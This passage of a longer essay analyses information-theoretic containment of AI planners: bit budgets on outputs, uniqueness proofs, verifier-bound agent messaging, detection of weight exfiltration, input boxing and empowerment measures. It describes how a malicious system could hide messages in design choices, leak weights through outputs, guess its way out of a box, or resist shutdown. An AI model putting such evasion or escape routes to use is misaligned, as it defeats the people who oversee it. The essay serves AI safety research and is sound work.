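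A proof that an answer is unique doesn't make it safe to use. Suppose the only recipe that meets the specification has a 10 per cent chance of starting a fire. If a coin toss decided whether to release it, the risk would be 5 per cent. By the counting bound, an AI system with one bit can at most double that to 10 per cent, which is the risk of the recipe itself. Somebody still has to check the recipe's effects against a world model, and uniqueness doesn't correct a model that omits solvent vapour. It only stops the AI system from exploiting the omission by picking the most dangerous of several correct recipes. Over many questions, the system could still select dangerous recipes to some extent by refusing to release others, for instance by withholding 23 safe recipes in a day and releasing the one that will start a fire.

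Critics doubt that many tasks have provably unique answers. One asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify. Supporters concede that natural language is too open-ended to specify formally, but expect the approach to suit electricity grids, supply chains and some research and development. Even there, I expect most specifications to allow many solutions, since engineers rarely care about every detail of a design.

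AI systems have become much better at proving that answers are correct. In November 2025 Tegmark reported that they could write programs with correctness proofs in 82 per cent of cases in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Those rates are probably higher by now. But a correctness proof doesn't show that a program is the only correct one, and there are countless ways to write a correct program.

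### When many answers are correct

In an online discussion of provably safe AI, Dalrymple said that when a task has several correct answers, engineers could start by putting equivalent answers into a standard form. If a recipe lists ten reagents and their order doesn't matter, the AI system can arrange them in 10! = 3,628,800 ways and hide almost 22 bits in the order. Sorting the list alphabetically removes those bits.

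Other equivalent answers are hard to standardize. For example, two programs may always produce the same results even though their code looks completely different. Engineers could keep the answer hidden and let users query it if the users first prove that every equivalent answer would give the same reply. Users could then run a hidden program on their own data but couldn't read its code.

Many tasks also have several correct answers with different effects. If engineers can prove that there are at most M such answers, the AI system's choice among them carries at most log₂ M bits. For example, a system that can either give one of three recipes or refuse has four possible messages, so its choice carries at most 2 bits. Dalrymple wanted to tightly limit the total information that the system could send to people, insecure computers and machines that make biological sequences, and suggested that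 "maybe 2 bits per day is okay". He gave no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as a rough guess.

If there are too many correct answers, Dalrymple would make the choice partly random. He suggested using GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to sample from many good solutions instead of looking for the single best one. Engineers would then try to bound the KL divergence between the system's behaviour and an average of all correct behaviours. He had not worked out the details.

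A KL limit gives weak protection against rare events, so a likelihood-ratio cap would be safer. Another online proposal can provide one. Suppose 5,000 recipes meet the specification. The AI system selects a group of at least 2,500 and proves that the group is that large. A random number generator outside the system's control then draws one recipe from it. No recipe is more than twice as likely to be drawn as it would be in a draw from all 5,000. The users must see only the recipe drawn, because the group could encode a long message. The system can restrict the draw to the better half of the recipes, but it can't ensure that the best one is drawn.

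Reducing the leakage to zero may be impractical. A comment in the discussion with Dalrymple predicted that computing time would grow by a factor like log(1/ε), where ε is the leakage engineers will accept. On that view, they might limit leakage to about one bit per sentence, or 1,000 bits in a text of 1,000 sentences. That would stop someone from smuggling out a gigabyte, but not a short message. The formula alone doesn't justify this pessimism, because cutting ε from a thousandth of a bit to a millionth only doubles log(1/ε). The difficulty may lie in the basic computing time that this factor multiplies, which is unknown.

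Dalrymple also acknowledged that a malicious system could hide messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design that meets its specification. He expected the GFlowNet's training to discourage this by penalizing complicated descriptions and heavily biased choices. A critic replied that such penalties would probably discourage helpful behaviour too, and that a system can manipulate people by leaving things out.

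### What researchers have built

Some of these ideas now exist in software. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) describes a system for preventing AI agents from exchanging secret signals in messages that look harmless. For example, a sender who can put a message's three fields in any order can hide about 2.6 bits in the choice among the six possible orders. The verifier accepts a message only if it is in a standard form, follows a fixed set of rules and comes with evidence that the sender applied them. If the rules leave a tie, public random numbers can settle it.

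Tailor proves that the leakage from a whole conversation is at most the sum of the limits for each message, even if the agents adapt each message to what came before. The total includes an estimated allowance for routes that the verifier doesn't fully close, such as timing, and the bound fails if that estimate is too low.

He also proves that if the rules allow M different plans and the agents can freely choose among them, the choice can carry at least log₂ M bits. With 16 valid plans, that is 4 bits per message, however strictly the verifier controls the format. Engineers therefore have to take the choice of plan away from the agents or count those bits in the budget.

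*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different threat, in which an attacker who controls the server running a language model could hide the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in ordinary replies to users. The model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible token, then uses a random number to select one.

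If the random numbers come from a known starting value, or seed, a trusted server can repeat the calculation and check each token. Small numerical differences between computers sometimes make the two servers disagree, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches. An attacker can hide information only within that tolerance. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues bounded the hidden information at less than 0.5 per cent of what the attacker could otherwise send. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

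This is useful against theft, but it allows far more than a few bits. Sending a terabyte in 200 days requires 40 billion bits a day, 20 billion times Dalrymple's figure. The check also detects only tampering with the model's output. If the model's original output contains a hidden message, the trusted server will calculate the same output and accept it.

According to *how would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, the model's output is the one channel that engineers can't restrict by capping its bandwidth, because producing output is the purpose of the data centre. A planner that only has to name a compound doesn't have this problem. A plain cap on outgoing data is also much easier to inspect than a proof of uniqueness. Rinberg says the cap should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or depend only on the width of a wire.

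### How many bits can a person safely receive?

Setting a bit budget is difficult partly because nobody knows how little information it takes to manipulate someone. One critic of Guaranteed Safe AI asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A reader suggested assuming that people are safe from any attack that uses fewer than N bits. Under that assumption, if each use of the AI system reveals at most one bit, people can safely use it fewer than N times.

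This avoids modeling the mind, but the reader acknowledged that good values of N are unknown. Experiments with human persuaders or today's AI systems would not establish them, because a more capable system might need fewer bits. The reader suggested using the first few bits from an AI system to find a higher safe value of N. That works only if those bits are safe and the answers are honest.

N also depends on the period it covers. The reader thought that 1,000 hostile bits in a minute would be more dangerous than 1,000 spread over a year, since people would have less time to think or ask for advice. The system would therefore need several limits, perhaps per minute, per day and per year. The assumption covers only information, so engineers would need separate checks on physical influences such as drugs and disease.

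N also doesn't count everything a person reads. A proof of uniqueness might let an AI system release a 500-page design while choosing only one bit, but an engineer who opens it still reads 500 pages. The system couldn't tailor the contents to that engineer because it didn't choose them. They might still mislead or upset someone, so people have to check for that effect too.

### Adding up bits over time and copies

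An AI system that sends 2 bits a day sends 730 bits a year, which is 91 characters in 8-bit code, or about one sentence. A hundred copies send 73,000 bits a year, or about 1,500 words.

How much this matters depends on whether the messages' effects can combine. Suppose a random 2-bit message has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm on a given day. If each message acts separately, the AI system can raise the chance to at most four in a billion per message, and these risks add across messages. If the effects can combine, engineers have to apply the counting bound to the whole sequence. The last column of the table assumes that a random sequence of the same length has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm.

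| Copies and period | Total bits | Highest chance of harm if messages act separately | Highest chance of harm if messages combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, 1 day | 2 | 4 in a billion | 4 in a billion |
| 1 copy, 1 year | 730 | about 1 in 685,000 | No useful limit |
| 100 copies, 1 day | 200 | 1 in 2.5 million | No useful limit |
| 100 copies, 1 year | 73,000 | about 1 in 6,800 | No useful limit |

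For messages that combine, the bound becomes vacuous after 15 days with one copy, or in less than four hours with 100 copies sending bits at a steady rate.

The reader who proposed N suggested that each copy could have its own budget if someone proved that the copies can't coordinate. Cutting the connections between them wouldn't prove this, because copies of the same model may reason the same way, so each could work out which part of a message to send without hearing from the others. Without such a proof, all the copies have to share one budget. If people could safely receive 1,000 bits a year, each of 100 copies could send 10, or one yes-or-no answer about every five weeks.

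## Does limiting what a planner can observe limit what it can do?

Engineers can also cap the number of bits that flow into a planner. A planner can exploit a fact about its surroundings only if it knows or guesses that fact. In the earlier example of 1,024 compounds, each dangerous under its own rare condition, a planner that can't observe the conditions does no better than picking at random, because every compound carries the same one-in-a-billion risk.

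A planner that sees a little can gain a little. Let P₀ be the highest probability of harm that a planner can achieve without observing anything, and Pₖ the highest it can achieve after receiving k bits. A planner without the bits could pick one of the 2ᵏ possible readings at random and act as if it had received that one. It would be right once in 2ᵏ times, so P₀ is at least Pₖ/2ᵏ, or

Pₖ ≤ 2ᵏ·P₀.

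With 3 bits about the conditions, the planner can reach at most 8 in a billion. The argument also holds if the bits arrive one at a time and depend on the planner's earlier actions. It resembles the counting bound for outgoing messages, but the baseline is less favorable, because P₀ is the most harm a planner could do without those bits, using everything it already knows.

### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

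Another limit uses entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty in bits. The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved in 2000 that

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C).

The terms are:

- X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and X′ is its state afterwards.
- ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) is the uncertainty that the controller removes.
- C is the action the controller chooses, and I(X;C) is the number of bits that this choice reflects about the state, which the controller must have gathered by observing it.
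- ΔH_blind is the most uncertainty that any controller could remove without looking, given the same actions and the most favourable starting probabilities.

Suppose two valves are each independently equally likely to be open (1) or shut (0), so their state has 2 bits of entropy. A controller has to set both to 0, but it can only flip a valve or leave it alone. If it observes neither valve, it can't reduce the entropy, because flipping a random bit gives another random bit. If it observes one valve, it can shut that one and remove 1 bit, and if it observes both, it can remove 2. A sensor that is wrong 11 per cent of the time supplies about half a bit per valve. A controller that acts on its readings leaves each valve open 11 per cent of the time, so about half a bit of uncertainty remains per valve.

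If we add a lever that shuts both valves whatever their positions, a blind controller can remove both bits by pulling it. ΔH_blind is then 2, and the controller needs no information.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, later gave a short proof:

1. Sort all the possible cases by the action c that the controller takes. Within one group, the uncertainty about the starting state is H(X|c).
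2. Within that group, the controller does exactly what a blind controller would do if it always took action c. It therefore removes at most ΔH_blind.
3. Averaged over the groups, at least H(X|C) − ΔH_blind remains. Mixing the groups together again can't reduce the uncertainty, so H(X′) is at least this large.
4. The controller therefore removes at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_blind. The first two terms are the definition of I(X;C).

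One bit of observation can improve control by more than one bit, unless the blind controller used for comparison may start from the most favourable probabilities. *Proof Explained* gives an example. A machine holds a 5-bit code. If the controller enters the same code, the machine resets to 00000, and if not, it jumps at random to one of the other 31 codes. Suppose the code is equally likely to be either of two known values. A controller that looks gathers 1 bit, always enters the right code and leaves no uncertainty. A blind controller is wrong half the time and leaves about 3.5 bits of uncertainty, so one observed bit has improved the result by about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because ΔH_blind is zero, since a blind controller that starts with a known code also ends with no uncertainty.

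Engineers could also use the theorem to look for side channels. If a planner removes more uncertainty than its metered observations allow, it must be getting information some other way. But this test can miss a lot. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a controller sees four of the five bits in a code and removes 2.17 bits of entropy. ΔH_blind is 1 bit, so the theorem shows only that the controller had at least 1.17 bits of information.

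The bigger problem for safety is that entropy doesn't measure harm. An explosion that scatters glass across a laboratory makes the laboratory's state less predictable, and the theorem doesn't limit increases in uncertainty. A robot arm that sweeps every flask off a shelf reduces uncertainty about the shelf, because the shelf is then certain to be empty, but the arm can do this without a sensor.

### Input boxing

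Elliot McKernon and Justin Shovelain of Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research group, used the theorem as the basis for a way to contain AI systems. They call it input boxing, in contrast to output boxing, which restricts what a system can send or do. In their account, the information available to an agent at time t is

I(t) = I₀ + (bits gathered so far) − (bits used so far),

where I₀ is what it knew at the start. Let E be the information about its surroundings that its smallest escape plan requires. The agent is boxed as long as I(t) is less than E. Nothing in this definition depends on how intelligent the agent is, and McKernon and Shovelain assume that it extracts everything its data could possibly reveal. Even a low-resolution camera might then tell it a good deal, since nearby voices and magnetic fields can slightly disturb the picture.

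They also suggest milder versions. Developers could withhold only the information the agent would need to escape, or let it see only day-old data, which would make it much weaker at fast activities such as trading shares. Evaluators could also use input boxing in tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour.

A planner can satisfy this definition and still escape by luck. If the plan needs a 10-bit code and the planner knows 7 of the bits, it has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the other three. Subtracting used bits is also optimistic, because a planner still knows a password after using it, even though a reading of which flask is hot goes out of date once the planner moves the flasks. Someone also has to estimate E, which is as hard as estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message.

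### A password that unlocks a million bits

Wentworth, whose result on bits of optimization appeared earlier, conjectured that observing N bits lets a system perform at most N additional bits of optimization. To make this precise, he imagined giving the system a random goal and asking how many bits about that goal someone could read from the outcome. Suppose the outcome is a single bit, equal to the planner's action if a hidden coin shows heads and to its opposite if the coin shows tails. If the planner can't see the coin, the outcome is random whatever it does. Seeing the coin lets it choose the outcome, so one observed bit adds one bit of optimization, the most the conjecture allows.

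Wentworth then found a counterexample, with help from readers. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits, but only if the message includes the right 50-bit password. A planner that has to guess the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so on average it sends about a billionth of a bit. If it observes the password first, it can send the full million, so 50 bits of observation add almost a million bits of optimization.

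Observing even one bit can let a planner send hundreds more bits on average. Suppose a 1,000-bit message gets through only if its last bit matches a coin toss. A planner that sees the toss can always send 999 bits of its choice, while one that doesn't gets through half the time and so averages about 500. The observed bits multiply the chance of getting through by 2⁵⁰ in the earlier example and by 2 in this one, the most the bound Pₖ ≤ 2ᵏ·P₀ allows.

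Capping the number of bits the planner can output would limit the damage it can do. If it can send only 10 bits, the outcome can reflect at most 10 bits of its goal, no matter how many passwords it knows.

The counterexample doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because they measure how much uncertainty a controller removes, while Wentworth measures how much choice the planner has over the outcome. Suppose the channel leads to a blank disk. With the password, the planner can write any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ messages, which is a million bits of optimization. But the disk's contents were already certain, so writing a particular message removes no uncertainty.

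If the disk instead starts out full of random bits, the planner can overwrite them with zeros and remove a million bits of entropy after observing only 50. The theorem allows this because ΔH_blind is calculated for the starting probabilities most favourable to a blind controller. These include the case where the password is certain to be fifty zeros, so a controller that always enters fifty zeros could wipe the disk without observing anything. ΔH_blind is therefore a million bits, and the bound is 1,000,050 bits. This bound is correct but doesn't help anyone who is relying on the password being secret.

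McKernon and Shovelain reply that a password is useful only because it lets the agent gather or unlock more information, which input boxing would also prevent. They argue that the value of a piece of information at any moment is bounded by the bits it contains plus what the agent already knew. This is a fair reply for a break-in that happens in stages, where each password reveals a file containing the next. It doesn't work for Wentworth's example, in which the planner sends everything at once and never receives another bit. The million bits it sends come from what it already had, so whether input boxing limits the planner depends on its prior knowledge.

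### What else the planner has to know

dr s examined this prior knowledge in a toy world made of a string of N bits. Fixed rules rearrange the bits, and every step is reversible, as the laws of physics appear to be at small scales. The planner can set the bits in one region and read those in another, and it wants to control a third.

The simplest lock in this world compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. Building it takes three basic operations, each acting on three positions. In a world of N bits, naming one position takes log₂ N bits, or about 20 if N is a million, so a full description of the lock takes about 9 × 20 = 180 bits. The planner needs this description as well as the key, and gains control of only one bit.

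The lock also needs two "fuel" bits, one known to be 0 and the other known to be 1. A reversible world can't erase anything, so the fuel bits have to hold the result of the comparison. Afterwards they are no longer in a known state, and the planner can't use them again. These requirements depend on the world's rules, however. If the world's basic operation is itself a lock, the description takes only 80 bits and the lock needs no fuel.

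A planner needs far fewer bits of knowledge when its world follows regular rules. Suppose a lock moves a million bits in a world of about a billion. Listing every position separately would take about 120 million bits, but a short instruction to repeat the same step along the string takes about 140. Real laws of nature are regular in this way. A reader of Wentworth's question gave the example of the Haber process, which makes ammonia. A few bits are enough to name the right catalyst, which lets people produce enormous amounts of fertilizer and explosives.

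Gaps in the planner's knowledge matter more in long plans. If the planner doesn't know a fraction u of the operations, those operations scramble the N bits it relies on, and after t operations only a share e^(−ut/N) of the bits is still usable. With a million bits and a tenth of the operations unknown, half the bits are unusable after about 7 million operations. A planner that can't make new observations would therefore lose control during a long plan, but it might finish a short one before that happens.

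### Knowledge from training

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem counts only what a controller knows about the system's current state, not what it knows about the effects of each action. *Proof Explained* lists extending the theorem to cover knowledge of effects as an open problem. Touchette and Lloyd left memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much knowledge of this other kind a good policy contains. They consider an environment with n states and m possible actions in each, where each action has some probability of leading to each of the other states. A policy assigns one action to every state, so there are mⁿ policies. At first, an observer treats every possible set of these probabilities as equally likely.

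Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is. By this symmetry, each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is worth

log₂ mⁿ = n·log₂ m bits.

The result holds for any reward that varies from state to state. If a laboratory controller has 1,000 possible states and 4 actions in each, its optimal policy carries 2,000 bits about the laboratory. Reading the current state takes only about 10 bits per step. A meter on the controller's sensors would record only those 10 bits, not the 2,000 bits already in the policy from training.

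A large language model can store far more. A one-terabyte model can hold up to 8 trillion bits, although nobody knows how many would help it cause harm. If engineers count these bits as observations, the factor 2ᵏ makes the bound too loose to rule anything out. If they don't, the stored knowledge raises P₀ instead. For example, a planner that has learned chemistry needs no sensor to name a compound that explodes when dry. In the terms of input boxing, I₀ may exceed E before the planner receives any input.

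One response is to limit what the planner learns. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (MDL stands for minimum description length), Drexler (2015) proposed having one AI system rewrite another as the smallest program that can still learn well. Such a program would be unlikely to include vocabulary, history or plans for acting in the outside world. Engineers would then teach it only what a particular job requires, and restore a saved copy after each task so that it didn't accumulate information from its tasks.

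Limiting what a planner can observe can limit what it knows, because no system can deduce arbitrary facts by reasoning alone. However intelligent a system is, it can't work out the vocabulary of Chinese without some evidence about Chinese. But Drexler acknowledged that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world. He also warned that specialized systems that are safe individually might form a dangerous system when combined.

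This approach seems realistic for the laboratory. A model trained only on reaction data might choose compounds well even though its training data contained nothing about people, locks or computers. The approach is much less suitable for a general assistant, which is useful largely because it was trained on so much text, and the strongest planners today are general models.

### Facts newer than the planner

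Even with a general model, limiting observation can protect facts that didn't exist during training. Suppose the dangerous equipment in the laboratory requires a random 50-bit code that the chemists generate each morning. A planner that observes nothing has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it. If 20 bits reach the planner during the day, its chance on a single attempt is at most 2²⁰/2⁵⁰, or about one in a billion, however much it knows about chemistry or people. A million attempts would raise that limit to about one in a thousand, so the equipment should also lock after a few failures.

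Hiding hazards from the planner is different, because a planner with no harmful intent needs information about them. A vapour sensor that sends a single "safe" or "unsafe" reading gives the planner one bit. By the bound above, that bit can at most double the chance of harm the planner could have achieved without observing anything, and it lets the planner leave the hotplate off when there is vapour in the room.

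## Why can a small input have a large effect?

A planner can do great harm with a few joules or a few bits if its surroundings supply the rest. This is the main objection to physical limits on planners, and it goes like this:

1. A cap limits what crosses the boundary around the planner, such as the energy its arm delivers or the bits it sends.
2. Outside the boundary there are stores of energy, unstable objects and people who act on messages.
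3. A small push, spark or message can set these off, and the size of the effect depends on them much more than on the trigger.
4. A planner that searches for ways to reach its goal can find triggers that an accident would rarely hit.
5. A cap on the trigger therefore doesn't limit the harm, unless engineers also know something about the surroundings.

### Maxwell and Mayer on triggers

Most of this argument dates from the nineteenth century. In his *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* of February 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system stable if a tiny change in its present state makes only a tiny difference later, and unstable if a tiny change can make a sizeable difference within a finite time. In the dangerous cases, he said, the system holds potential energy that it can't release until it reaches a certain configuration, and the work needed to get it there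 "bears no definite proportion to the energy developed in consequence". His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest and a "little word which sets the world a fighting".

The energy released is not in fixed proportion to the energy put in, as the flask on the laboratory shelf shows. Suppose the one-kilogram flask stands 1.5 metres above the floor, behind a lip 10 millimetres high. Lifting it over the lip takes about 0.1 joules, and the fall releases about 150 times as much. If the lip were only 1 millimetre high, the fall would release about 1,500 times as much energy as the lift required.

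For an unstable object, a smaller push may only delay the result. Take a weight balanced on top of a light rod one metre long, with no friction. If it starts a distance x₀ from the balance point, its distance after t seconds is roughly

x(t) ≈ ½·x₀·e^(3.1t).

A weight that starts a millionth of a millimetre off balance is 10 centimetres off after about six seconds. Starting a thousand times closer to the balance point delays this by only about two seconds.

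Real triggers usually need some minimum work, because hinges have friction and shelves have lips. Maxwell discussed this minimum in an 1879 *Letter to Galton*, on theories of how the will might steer the body without breaking the laws of physics. Most of these theories required the will to do a small but nonzero amount of "trigger-work". The mathematician Joseph Boussinesq had reduced the amount to exactly zero, but only by restricting certain constants of the motion to exact values, which Maxwell expected to prove a serious drawback.

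Julius Robert Mayer, one of the discoverers of the conservation of energy, published *Über Auslösung* ("on triggering") in 1876 (full Portuguese translation, *Sobre a Deflagração*, 2023). In 1842 he had argued that a cause always equals its effect, so that a given amount of motion produces a fixed amount of heat. In the 1876 essay he described a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen that explodes at a spark, and a gun that fires at the light pressure of a finger. He wrote that no quantitative relation exists between cause and effect in such cases. He saw no conflict with conservation of energy, because "cause" has another meaning here, in that the spark starts the explosion without supplying its energy.

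Mayer's ideas also reached philosophers, as Gerhard Wagner explains in a chapter of *Zyklos 2* (Endreß, Lichtblau and Moebius, 2015). In 1894 Wilhelm Windelband wrote that an explosion has two causes, the nature of the explosive material and a particular event that triggers it, such as a spark. The explosion needs both, and neither follows from the other. A cap on a planner's output restricts only the triggering event.

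Parts of triggering can be described mathematically, though Mayer concluded that it lies outside mathematics. Engineers have since measured the smallest spark that ignites each common gas. They can also calculate how much energy the gas will release, but they can't work out that amount from the size of the spark.

Maxwell and Mayer both thought that triggers matter in deliberate action as well as in accidents. Maxwell argued that unstable points are isolated and make up a negligible part of ordinary life, which is why people can often predict events. But he added that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of such points. Mayer thought people naturally want the greatest result for the least effort, and he remembered spending free afternoons as a boy pulling the lever that opened a mill's sluice gate. He wrote that if anyone could blow up the planet like a barrel of dynamite,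 there would always be people willing to do it. Even without such a desire, a planner that scores plans by their results, with a penalty for each joule or bit used, will favour triggers in its search.

### An energy bound that holds and doesn't help

The energy balance implies that the damage in the laboratory can't exceed E + A, where E is the energy the arm delivers and A is the available storage in the room. Suppose the room contains a litre of ethanol, which releases about 21 million joules when it burns. With an energy budget of 5 joules, the bound is 21,000,005 joules. If the engineers cut the budget by 80 per cent, to 1 joule, the bound falls by about 0.00002 per cent, to 21,000,001 joules.

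The stability guarantee for passive robots still holds if the bottle of ethanol catches fire and the laboratory burns down, because the bottle counts as a passive system and the fire only turns chemical energy into heat.

The ratio of the energy released to the energy that triggers the release has no natural limit. A litre of hydrogen at room temperature and pressure releases about 10,000 joules when it burns, and a spark of 20 microjoules can ignite it in air, so the energy released is about 500 million times that of the spark. The same spark can ignite 1,000 litres, which raises the ratio to about 500 billion.

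### The button and the bystander

Bits have the same weakness. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, looked for ways to discourage an AI system from gaining influence that it doesn't need. They would prefer, for example, that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never means to use the water there. One candidate measure is empowerment, the greatest number of bits that an agent's future actions can convey to the future state of its surroundings:

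empowerment over n steps = max I(A; Sₙ),

where A is the agent's next n actions, Sₙ is the state after those actions, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing them. This is the channel capacity from the agent to its surroundings. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and finding the key raises it.

Amodei and colleagues explain why penalizing empowerment would not quite work. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts off power to a million houses. Its only choice is whether to press the button, so it has at most one bit of empowerment. Another agent that can switch 20 desk lamps on and off separately has 20 bits. If the first agent could choose which houses kept their power, it would have up to a million bits.

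Empowerment can also overstate an agent's effect on the world. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, every action leaves a distinct trace, so empowerment is at its maximum even if nobody reads the notes. An agent that makes 1,000 choices, each among 1,024 options, would score 10,000 bits even if the notes were its only effect. Penalizing empowerment could even cause damage, because an agent can lower its empowerment by smashing a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

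The data-processing inequality doesn't help with the button, because it puts no limit on how many houses one bit of optimization affects.

Comparing the planner with a safe reference distribution gives a better bound than counting its options. Suppose the reference is a team of careful operators who mistakenly press the power-cutoff button once in 10,000 days. A planner with a likelihood-ratio cap of 2 can be at most twice as likely to press it, or once in 5,000 days on average. This bound is useful because the operators' record contains evidence about the button, which a count of options doesn't. If the reference were a coin toss that cut the power half the time, the same cap would give a vacuous bound of 1.

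Another approach is to measure the change in the surroundings directly. Amodei and colleagues consider comparing the future with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and penalizing the difference. But doing nothing may be dangerous if a robot is holding a heavy box, and the size of the difference depends on how designers describe the world. A spinning fan, for example, can be described as changing constantly or as never changing. This measure could count a blackout as a large effect, but only with a world model that includes the houses, and physical caps were meant to avoid relying on such a model.

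### A measure that changes with the time horizon

Measuring empowerment also requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, and the result can change abruptly with that choice. Alexander Turner pointed this out in the appendices to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) and to his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In one of his examples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, so it never converges as the horizon gets longer.

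A robot starts in the hall of a building with one hall and four rooms. From the hall it can enter any room, and from a room it can only return to the hall. After an odd number of steps it can be in any of the four rooms, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. After an even number it must be in the hall, so it has no empowerment. An inspector who looks only 10 steps ahead would conclude that the robot has no influence, even though it has 2 bits of empowerment at 11 steps.

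Looking only at the state on one date also misses sequences of states. Suppose one planner can set a valve today and again tomorrow, while another can set it today but must keep that setting tomorrow. Each can bring about two possible states on either day, so each has 1 bit of empowerment at both horizons. But the first planner can produce four histories and the second only two. This difference matters if the harm requires opening the valve and then shutting it.

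Turner suggests that counting whole histories might fix the measure, but he prefers his own, which is how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. This avoids the problem with even and odd steps. He acknowledges that, oddly, a person has the power to win a lottery under this measure, because some choice of ticket wins, even though the person doesn't know which. He therefore also defines a version that uses only the plans an agent can actually find. To calculate either version for a laboratory, engineers would again need a model of what each action leads to.

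### A few lines of code

A reader of Wentworth's proof gave the example of someone who sends a few lines of code to a remote server and starts a superintelligent AI system, which then reshapes the world. The reader argued that the sender has applied only a small amount of optimization, because the chance of typing those lines at random isn't very small.

A program of five 40-character lines takes 1,600 bits in 8-bit code, so random typing would produce it about once in 10⁴⁸² attempts. A planner limited to 10 bits couldn't send it. But if the program is already on the server and has a 10-bit number, the planner can start it by sending that number. The number of bits needed to cause a disaster therefore depends on what other people have already built and connected to the message line.

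Wentworth agreed with the reader's point but replied that the sender still couldn't choose what the new system would aim for, because that would take more bits. In this sense, a sender with few bits can't steer the world to any particular outcome that wasn't already fairly likely.

Some invented numbers show what the reply covers. Suppose one in 1,024 random messages would start a runaway system, and that system could end up in any of about a million (2²⁰) equally likely outcomes. To be sure of starting it, the planner needs

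log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

To choose the outcome as well, it needs

log₂(1,024 × 2²⁰) = 30 bits.

A planner with a budget of 10 bits lacks the 20 bits it needs to choose a particular outcome. This protects people only if most of the possible outcomes are harmless. If nearly all of them are disastrous, the planner can cause a disaster with 10 bits because it doesn't need to choose a particular one.

Many of the outcomes may well be bad. Amodei and colleagues note that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Turner proved that, in a range of environments, most goals have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. A system with a goal nobody chose might therefore resist being switched off. Turner's theorem is about agents that plan perfectly, though he extends it to many other ways of making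 decisions. It doesn't show that a particular system would be dangerous.

Wentworth's reply therefore weakens the worry about a planner that aims for one specific, unlikely future. Untargeted catastrophes, which are what safety engineers mostly fear, remain possible. The counting bound still applies to them, but in the example the factor of 1,024 it allows is enough to make a catastrophe certain.

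### The exchange rate between bits and joules

Physics does have an exchange rate between information and energy, and it might seem to offer a single limit for both. Erasing one bit of memory at temperature T releases at least

k·T·ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The exchange also works in reverse. A machine that knows which half of a box a gas molecule is in can use that one bit to extract up to the same amount of work from the surrounding heat.

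Converting one cap into the other gives absurd results. At this rate, 5 joules would be enough to erase about 1.7 × 10²¹ bits, and a limit that high wouldn't restrict any message a planner might send. Real computers use much more energy per bit than the minimum, but even at a billion times the minimum, 5 joules would cover more than a trillion bits. In the other direction, a 10-bit message corresponds to only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

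The minimum energy needed to handle a bit doesn't limit the effect of acting on it. If one press of a button cuts power to a million houses that each draw 500 watts, it interrupts the delivery of 500 million joules every second, more than 10²⁹ times the minimum energy for the bit.

A more complete energy balance shows where the difference comes from. If everything stays at room temperature, the work W that a machine can extract from its surroundings with the help of n bits of information satisfies

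W ≤ A + n·k·T·ln 2,

where A is the available storage. For a gas that has settled to an even temperature and pressure, A is zero and information is the only resource, so the exchange rate sets the limit. In the laboratory, A includes 21 million joules of ethanol, and 10 bits add 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules to that. What makes information dangerous is that it can tell a planner how and when to release the energy in A. Engineers therefore need separate caps on energy and information, and neither cap takes the place of knowing what the room contains.

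### Decision-energy density

A recent proposal tries to capture leverage in one number. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define the "decision-energy density" of a person or AI system as

λ × ι × ρ,

where λ is how many decisions it makes in a given time, ι is their average impact, and ρ is how many places or processes carry each decision out. A planner that chooses 24 compounds a day for one laboratory, with an average impact of £100 per choice, would score £2,400 a day. If ten laboratories followed its choices, it would score £24,000.

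This number is sensible for both empowerment examples. The button scores highly because one decision reaches a million houses, and the bystander's notebook scores almost nothing because the notes have no impact. But someone must first supply the impact figure, which a meter at the boundary can't measure. Predicting it requires the same world model that may have left out the solvent vapour. An average also hides rare disasters. A million decisions that each cost £1 score the same as one that costs £1 million and 999,999 that cost nothing.

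Shu and Wei acknowledge that decision-energy isn't a conserved physical quantity, and they compare it to economists' idea of market power. It describes leverage, and because it isn't conserved, nobody can use it to derive a bound like E + A. Shu and Wei also say that the model still needs calibration for each sector.

One part of the paper needs no such measure. If each action has an independent probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss in N actions is

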